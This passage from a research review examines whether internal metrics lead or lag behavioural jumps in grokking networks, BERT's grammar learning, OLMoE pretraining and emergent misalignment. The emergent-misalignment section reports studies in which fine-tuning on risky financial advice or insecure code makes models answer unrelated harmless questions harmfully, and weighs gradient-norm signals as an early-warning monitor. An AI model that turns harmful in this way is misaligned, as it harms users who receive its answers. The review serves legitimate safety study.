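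The rank was probably already falling at the jump, and most of the 18,000-step lag is a long tail. With thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, the median lags for addition are 11,500, 18,000 and 24,750 steps. The three lags would be nearly equal if the rank had stayed constant for a long time and then fallen quickly. They are even more spread out than if the rank had lost a constant fraction of its remaining distance at every step from the jump onwards.

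Truong also tested whether the architecture affects the lag, this time with ordinary weight decay and no fixed weight size. Truong measured what share of the rank's total fall over training was complete at the jump. The share was 0.66 in the feed-forward network and 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's activations to a standard mean and spread. Adding LayerNorm to the transformer and changing nothing else lowered the share to 0.25. If the transformer's rank started at 40 and ended at 10, it would be about 14 at the jump without LayerNorm and about 33 with it.

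One possible reason for the delay is that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so the network might answer correctly before the embedding has compressed. Truong tested this with a transformer that standardised only the scale of the embedding's output, and decided beforehand that the share would have to be below 0.40 to support the idea. It was 0.90, so insensitivity to the embedding's scale doesn't explain the delay. The LayerNorm comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

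All of this comes from a single-author preprint that nobody appears to have replicated. Some related evidence comes from Brown and colleagues. According to Truong, they found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations in networks learning modular division rose as generalisation began and then fell below its earlier level.

### Does low rank arrive with the jump?

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, seem to report the opposite. They largely copied Nanda and colleagues' transformer for modular addition and found that the drop in validation loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior" in the weights. Without weight decay, the network neither grokked nor developed low-rank weights when trained on 30% of the data, but with 90% it generalised and had low-rank weights from early in training.

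The same group presented the claim in a workshop paper, *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yunis and colleagues, 2024). Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), repeats it and adds a 12-layer network that groks on handwritten digits. These all belong to one line of work, so they are not independent replications. Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, studied similar deep networks and also linked generalisation to the rank of the features. They suggest that this rank is a better indicator of generalisation than the size of the weights.

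Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues. There are several possible reasons for the disagreement.

The two groups define effective rank differently, but this probably doesn't explain Truong's later date. Yunis and colleagues don't square the singular values, and they divide the entropy by the largest possible rank instead of taking its exponential. Suppose four equal singular values gradually become two equal ones and two zeros. When the values are 3, 3, 1 and 1, Truong's measure has completed 62% of its fall, and Yunis and colleagues' measure only 19%. In this example, the difference in formulas makes Truong's measure change earlier.

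The choice of matrix may matter more. Truong's main result is about the embedding, while Yunis and colleagues look at every weight matrix. Truong also cites an experiment with weak weight decay in which the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the next layer's rank fell. In Truong's own transformers, however, the rank of the other matrices measured was also above its final value at the jump, most of all in the output weights of the feed-forward block.

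The resolution of the plots could also hide a lag. Yunis and colleagues averaged their plots over three seeds, which blurs the transition if the runs grok at different times. The thesis therefore shows a single seed of the modular-addition run, and Yunis still describes the changes as coinciding. A delay of 10,000 steps before the rank began to fall should be visible on such a plot, but a long, shallow tail is easy to overlook.

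The disagreement between Yunis and colleagues and Truong is best explained by how they date the change in rank, together with the architecture. Yunis and colleagues give no explicit rule, but they describe the onset of low rank, while Truong dates the point at which rank has nearly settled, so the same curve can fit both descriptions. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also has no LayerNorm, and in Truong's transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the compression was complete by the time accuracy reached 90%. The two groups therefore hardly disagree about that type of network. They may still disagree about feed-forward networks, where rank at the jump can be several times its final value. Dating the change both ways in the same runs would resolve most of the disagreement.

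### Generalising at high rank

In Truong's setting with the smallest fixed weight size, the addition networks reached about 99% test accuracy, but their embeddings never compressed. The effective rank was about 46 at the jump and still about 42 at the end. With the next largest weight size, it fell from about 48 to 12. Truong reasonably leaves the first setting out of the timing analysis because there was no compression to time. But that setting shows that a network can generalise almost perfectly without a low-rank embedding. The transformer with LayerNorm also shows this, since it generalised when only a quarter of its compression had happened.

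Falling rank in the embedding is therefore unlikely to cause the rise in accuracy in these networks. It could still reflect either consolidation or the removal of unused structure. Deleting the disappearing directions at the jump could have helped show which, but Truong didn't do this. Yunis and colleagues ran a similar test on larger networks for images, speech and text. At each point in training, they deleted the weaker half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, and performance stayed close to the full network's. But Truong cites work by Xu on networks that learned several modular tasks at once, where removing the weak directions broke the solution.

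The lag does little to distinguish reorganisation from thresholded readout, because both can produce it. If accuracy jumps when a gradual change passes some level, the change will often continue beyond that level. Weight decay may also take thousands of steps to remove the remnants of an old mechanism after the network has quickly switched to a new one. A long lag is mainly evidence against a strong form of reorganisation in which the whole network reaches its final state at the jump.

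Truong's runs are evidence against the simplest version of a single gradual process. When test accuracy passed 90%, the effective rank was about 50 in the fastest addition settings and about 10 in the slowest. If rank and accuracy both depended only on one latent variable, runs with the same accuracy should have had roughly the same rank. Larger fixed weight sizes also tended to delay grokking but had little consistent effect on when compression finished. However, fixing the weights at different sizes could itself change how rank relates to the latent variable, so comparing different seeds at a single size would be a cleaner test.

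A closely related metric, the spectral entropy used by Truong and colleagues, collapsed about 1,020 steps before grokking. It is the logarithm of the effective rank of the activations, divided by its maximum. They point out that a network can reorganise its activations without a proportional change in its weight matrices, so the entropy and the embedding's rank could really change at different times. But their date for the entropy doesn't require it to have settled, while Truong's date for the embedding's rank does. That difference alone would tend to place the entropy's change before the jump and the rank's change after it.

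### The size of the weights

The total size of the weights, or weight norm, is the hardest of these metrics to place in time. Golwala dates its change to the first checkpoint at which it is below 75% of its value at step 3,000. In all eight main runs on multiplication modulo 97, this checkpoint came after accuracy had passed 95%, by an average of 450 steps (standard deviation 200). Golwala interprets the fall as weight decay removing weights that the general solution no longer needs, and calls it a consequence of grokking.

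However, the rule requires a large fall, so it probably dates the fall later than it began. At Golwala's settings, weight decay shrinks a weight by 0.1% per step, so weight decay alone would take about 290 steps to shrink every weight by a quarter, and longer if the training loss kept some of them large. The average lag was 450 steps, so the fall may well have begun around the jump or before it.

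The baseline can also lengthen the lag. In a run trained on half the data, the network grokked at step 3,100 and the weight norm crossed its threshold at step 5,400. If the weights had already begun to shrink by step 3,000, that earlier fall did not count towards the threshold, which required a further 25% drop.

Weight norm led the transition by 12,600 steps in the run on combining rearrangements of five objects, although Golwala's summary says it consistently lags and Truong repeats this. In discussing this run, Golwala puts the change in weight norm at around step 12,500 instead of 7,600, apparently mistaking the length of the lead for the step at which the change occurred.

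Golwala's other runs rule out some simple explanations for the reversal. The network that showed it had two layers instead of one, but on modular multiplication the weight norm still lagged, by 800 steps with two layers and by 600 with four. Slow grokking isn't enough to explain it either, since a multiplication network trained on only 20% of the data took 15,800 steps to grok and its weight norm still lagged by 1,100. The reversed run's task and wider layers remain possible causes, as does chance, since there was only one seed. Golwala's paper is also a single-author preprint, and the lead in particular needs replication.

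Shrinking weights could contribute to the jump even if the weight norm reliably lags behind it. When Golwala cut weight decay before the jump, grokking came more than 10,000 steps later on average, even though the weight norm normally crosses its threshold only after the jump.

The direction of the change in weight norm also varies. Truong and colleagues found that the norm grew rapidly during memorisation and then levelled off, before the spectral entropy collapsed. In Truong's transformer with LayerNorm, the norm grew after grokking while the embedding's rank fell. Yunis and colleagues found that the network trained on 90% of the data without weight decay had a much larger weight norm than the one that grokked, though both had low-rank weights. A small weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has found a general or low-rank solution.

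In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition transformer, the sum of squared weights declined smoothly for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped, then fell more sharply during the cleanup phase. This metric leads the jump by thousands of epochs if it is dated by the start of its decline, roughly ties with the jump if dated by its steepest part, and could lag if dated by when it settles.

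## Orderings in language models

Researchers rarely understand a language model well enough to compute an equivalent of restricted loss, so they pick an internal metric that seems relevant and compare when it changes with when test scores change. Apart from induction heads, grammar learning is one of the most closely studied cases.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. During training, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests", the word it describes, while another links "nests" to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

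The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) measures how often attention heads correctly identify a word's parent, the word it modifies. It is computed on 1,000 newspaper documents with grammatical annotations that give each word's parent. Each head's guess is the word that shares the most attention with the given word, in either direction. The UAS is the share of correct guesses when the best head is used for each type of relation.

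The behavioural metrics are the loss on hidden words and accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Chen and colleagues date the rise of a metric f to the step t with the sharpest upward bend:

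bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose a metric is 10, 10, 40 and 50 at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, and Δ is 5,000. The bend is 30 at step 20,000 and −20 at step 25,000, so the rule dates the rise to step 20,000, where it starts.

In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS rose sharply as this drop began, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise faster during the second part of the drop. UAS therefore changed at the same time as one behavioural metric, the loss, and less than about 10,000 steps before the other, BLiMP accuracy.

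We would expect the tie with the loss if attending to related words immediately helps the model predict hidden ones. The lead over BLiMP doesn't come from comparing one metric's start with the other's finish, since both dates mark the start of a rise. Grammatical judgements may depend on syntactic attention, or a single quantity may drive both metrics, with BLiMP needing more of it to start rising.

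UAS itself rises abruptly, so its lead isn't evidence of slow hidden progress. To check whether the scoring rules caused the jumps in UAS and BLiMP accuracy, Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the amount of attention on the right word, and BLiMP accuracy with the grammatical sentence's share of the two sentences' combined probability. Both jumps remained with these replacements, and also when the researchers plotted the metrics against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of training steps.

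However, both replacements respond unevenly to gradual change. Suppose a head chooses among 101 words, and 100 of them have the same score before the softmax. As the right word's score rises to 2, 4.6 and 7 above the others, its share of the attention goes from 1% to 7%, 50% and 92%. A steady rise in the score would therefore look fairly sudden in the attention share. The loss is less prone to this because it falls steadily as the right word's logit rises above the others, so its steep drop is better evidence that something in the network changed quickly.

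The intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations, measured in the same paper, is also hard to explain with a single latent variable. It fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets, while the loss kept falling. A single variable could produce this pattern only if the intrinsic dimension rises over part of that variable's range and falls over another part.

### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

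Chen and colleagues also changed the attention directly. For each pair of grammatically linked words, they took the largest attention weight any head gave the link in each direction. They summed these weights, multiplied the sum by a constant λ and added the result to the loss. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
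|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

When suppression lasted throughout training, UAS never spiked and BLiMP had no clear onset. BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower at step 100,000, about twice the standard error of the difference, and 13 points lower at step 300,000. The suppressed model was also worse at predicting hidden words, but general damage probably doesn't explain its lower BLiMP score, because promotion raised the loss even more without lowering BLiMP accuracy. When the researchers shifted the UAS onset, the BLiMP onset still came after it.

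These results make it likely that BERT's grammatical judgements depend on syntactic attention or something closely tied to it. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for complex grammar, but the suppressed model still scored well above 50%, and they acknowledge that it eventually developed other ways to handle some of the tests. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model paid less attention to nearby words in general, which could explain part of its lower score. Penalising attention to unlinked words at the same distances would help separate the two effects.

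Across 25 separately trained BERT models, UAS, which measures syntactic attention, was not correlated with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, the BLiMP onset came before UAS had levelled off. They suggest that UAS only has to reach some threshold for the grammatical ability to develop.

Early training can also determine whether the transition happens. After a brief suppression, UAS rose earlier and further than usual, though the small improvement in the loss had disappeared by step 300,000. After a long suppression, UAS never spiked. The suppressed model's loss also bent sharply at around step 6,000, apparently because the model learned to use more distant context. Lifting the suppression during that change gave the worst results.

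### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examine a claim by Turner and colleagues (2025) that a model switches sharply from aligned to misaligned behaviour. They report that Turner and colleagues linked this switch to a spike in the gradient norm and a rapid turn in the direction an adapter learns.

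An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, consists of two vectors. One determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and the other determines the direction it adds to the activations. To detect a turn in a vector v at step t, Rao and colleagues follow Turner and colleagues in computing the cosine of the angle between these two differences:

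v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses. Noise can also raise it, because random movements before and after step t give an average cosine of about 0. Rao and colleagues therefore leave out steps at which the vector barely moved.

The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the trainable weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative synthesis, reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the behavioural transition came well after the gradient norm peaked. A dependable gap would give developers time to stop training before a model's answers became harmful. But this is a brief second-hand report, and the size of the gap would depend on how Arnold and Lörch dated the behavioural change.

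Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, with about 700 steps in each phase. To measure behaviour, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

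The model became misaligned during the first phase, but the gradient norm had no clear spike except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious. This contradicts Turner and colleagues less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter to match the earlier work, but the gradient norms they plot come from rank-32 adapters throughout the network, trained at half the learning rate.

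This difference could easily hide a spike, because the gradient norm combines all the trainable weights. Suppose 100 adapters have equally large gradients and one of them triples. The combined norm rises by only 4%, whereas with a single adapter it would triple.

The spike near step 200 may also be more meaningful than Rao and colleagues suggest. In their rank-1 run, the adapter's direction turned sharply at about the same step. They report that this turn did not correlate with misalignment, but they compare it with misalignment in the rank-32 run. A fair test would measure the turn and misalignment in the same run, and repeat this with several data orders, because an unusual batch could have disturbed both runs at that step.

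The later phases are also hard to interpret. The sharp turn didn't recur, but in the rank-1 setting the model initially stayed aligned when risky training resumed, so there may have been no transition to detect. During safe training, misalignment dropped within five steps, and the turn measure needs five steps on either side, so it could hardly have detected the drop in advance.

Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient norm jumped whenever they switched datasets, whether to safe or risky advice. A detector based on it would therefore need to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The gradient norm could still be an early signal for a single small adapter, but their results give little reason to trust it in larger setups. A convincing test would fix the threshold in advance and include runs on safe advice to count false alarms.

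### Narrow learning comes first

An early signal of misalignment should also be compared with progress on the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and saved eight checkpoints per run. In the five runs it lists as misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Any metric that tracks the narrow task would therefore lead misalignment, much as memorisation leads grokking.

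The timing also varied a lot. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, and for one model it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. (These steps are all multiples of four, although the paper says that it saved checkpoints every five steps, so the dates may be slightly off.)

Emergent misalignment may appear more gradually than its name suggests. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), it rose logarithmically as the loss on the narrow task fell, and different learning schedules had little effect. As in the curve-collapse tests, one variable, here the loss, seems to explain most of the behaviour, but this doesn't show how quickly the loss changed. In some cases, it dropped quickly and then levelled off.

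The logarithmic relationship could also explain why misalignment appears so late. If misalignment increases by the same amount each time the loss halves, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much as a fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The model could then make most of its progress on the narrow task before its harmful answers became noticeable.

### Expert pathways in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An input's pathway lists the experts with the most routing weight in each layer.

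Li and colleagues track two internal metrics on training texts. Pathway distance is the edit distance between two texts' pathways, averaged over pairs. Pathway consistency compares the experts chosen in neighbouring layers, using the vectors the routers use to select them.

Pathway distance was low at first because nearly all texts took the same pathway. It rose as the model fitted individual texts, then fell. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as the model reusing the same computation for related texts. A low distance alone is not enough to show generalisation, because it is also low near the start of training.

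Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) count a training text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays low and close to its final value. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, an earlier version of their paper, they set the threshold so that 20–25% of texts were memorised before the last checkpoint. They date success on a test question to when the model begins to answer it correctly almost every time. They then group texts and questions by date and match the groups by similarity of content. In four matched pairs of groups from mathematics, the model succeeded on the questions 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps after it memorised the texts.

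These are leads for the training loss, not for the pathway metrics. Each group's sudden improvement comes partly from the grouping. If a model learned to answer 1,000 questions one at a time over the whole run, its overall accuracy would rise smoothly, but a group made up of the questions it learned around step 855,000 would still improve suddenly.

The evidence for the pathway metrics is their Pearson correlation with benchmark accuracy, which across four subject areas is between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. But Li and colleagues calculate these correlations only for the period after accuracy has begun its sustained rise. This leaves out the time when a lead would appear, so the correlations can show only that the metrics track accuracy.

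Even the evidence that the metrics track accuracy comes from few checkpoints. Li and colleagues used ten in total, and their rank correlations are consistent with only four to six per subject. In mathematics, for example, the correlations are −0.949 and 0.949, which four checkpoints would give if each metric kept rising or kept falling and two checkpoints had equal accuracy. The number of training steps would correlate with accuracy just as strongly if accuracy never fell, so it is an important baseline.

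Pathway distance may still change early. For texts memorised at step 125,000, it kept falling after that step, while the model answered the matched mathematics questions reliably only from step 490,000. However, Li and colleagues fit a smooth trend to the distance and don't identify when the change began, so they haven't established a lead time. Their consistency metric is also confusing, because its formula gives higher values for more erratic routing, yet they interpret its positive correlation with accuracy as a sign of smoother routing.

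Some controls support a connection between pathways and learning. Distances between texts from different subjects, such as mathematics and code, fluctuated but did not fall consistently, so a general drift in the routers is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues also found the same pattern in a smaller model they trained from scratch.

However, a pathway metric could stay flat while the neurons inside the experts reorganise substantially. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites a finding by OLMoE's developers that about 60% of routing decisions had settled after 1% of pretraining. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons inside OLMoE's experts by importance and found that the rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. The neurons often changed rank between neighbouring checkpoints even when at most 5% of the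 routing load moved to other experts.

### Why timing is harder to measure than in modular arithmetic

Checkpoints are often too far apart to time the lag between internal and behavioural metrics precisely. Li and colleagues' checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest delay they report is a single interval. In five public BERT runs that Chen and colleagues examined, UAS and BLiMP accuracy both rose within the first 20,000 steps, and the saved checkpoints were too sparse to show which rose first. Rao and colleagues saved adapters every five steps but say they evaluated behaviour at every 25th checkpoint, which would put the behavioural measurements 125 steps apart.

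For language models, researchers also can't check an internal metric against a complete description of the final mechanism. Nanda and colleagues could test their account of modular addition by replacing the logits with five cosines, but UAS has no comparable test. It measures how well individual heads match grammatical annotations, so it could miss BERT combining several heads to judge a sentence or using information the annotations leave out.

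Language models learn many skills at once, and an average over them can hide the order in which they appear. If a benchmark has 67 tests, and each jumps from 50% to 100% within 100 steps, one after another, average accuracy climbs steadily for 6,700 steps. An internal metric that changes 500 steps before the last test does would lead that test but lag the start of the average's rise by about 6,100 steps. BLiMP has a milder version of this problem, since accuracy on some of its tests fell at the UAS onset, while most improved later. Plotting each test separately would show these differences.

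Behavioural scores add further uncertainty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, one question format almost always produced the most misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, because their models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They also found that safe training seemed to protect the model against later risky training only because the safe answers were longer. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

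The grader's cutoff can create a jump as well. Suppose alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. If the average falls from 60 to 40, then to 20, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 16%, then to 84%. Plotting the average score beside this share would help reveal a gradual decline.

Benchmark scores may not measure the pretrained checkpoint itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each OLMoE checkpoint for three epochs before testing it, because the original model was poor at following instructions. A late improvement in scores could therefore mean either that the checkpoint had acquired a skill or that it had become easier to fine-tune. Testing the original checkpoints with worked examples in the prompt would help distinguish the two, because it leaves the weights unchanged.
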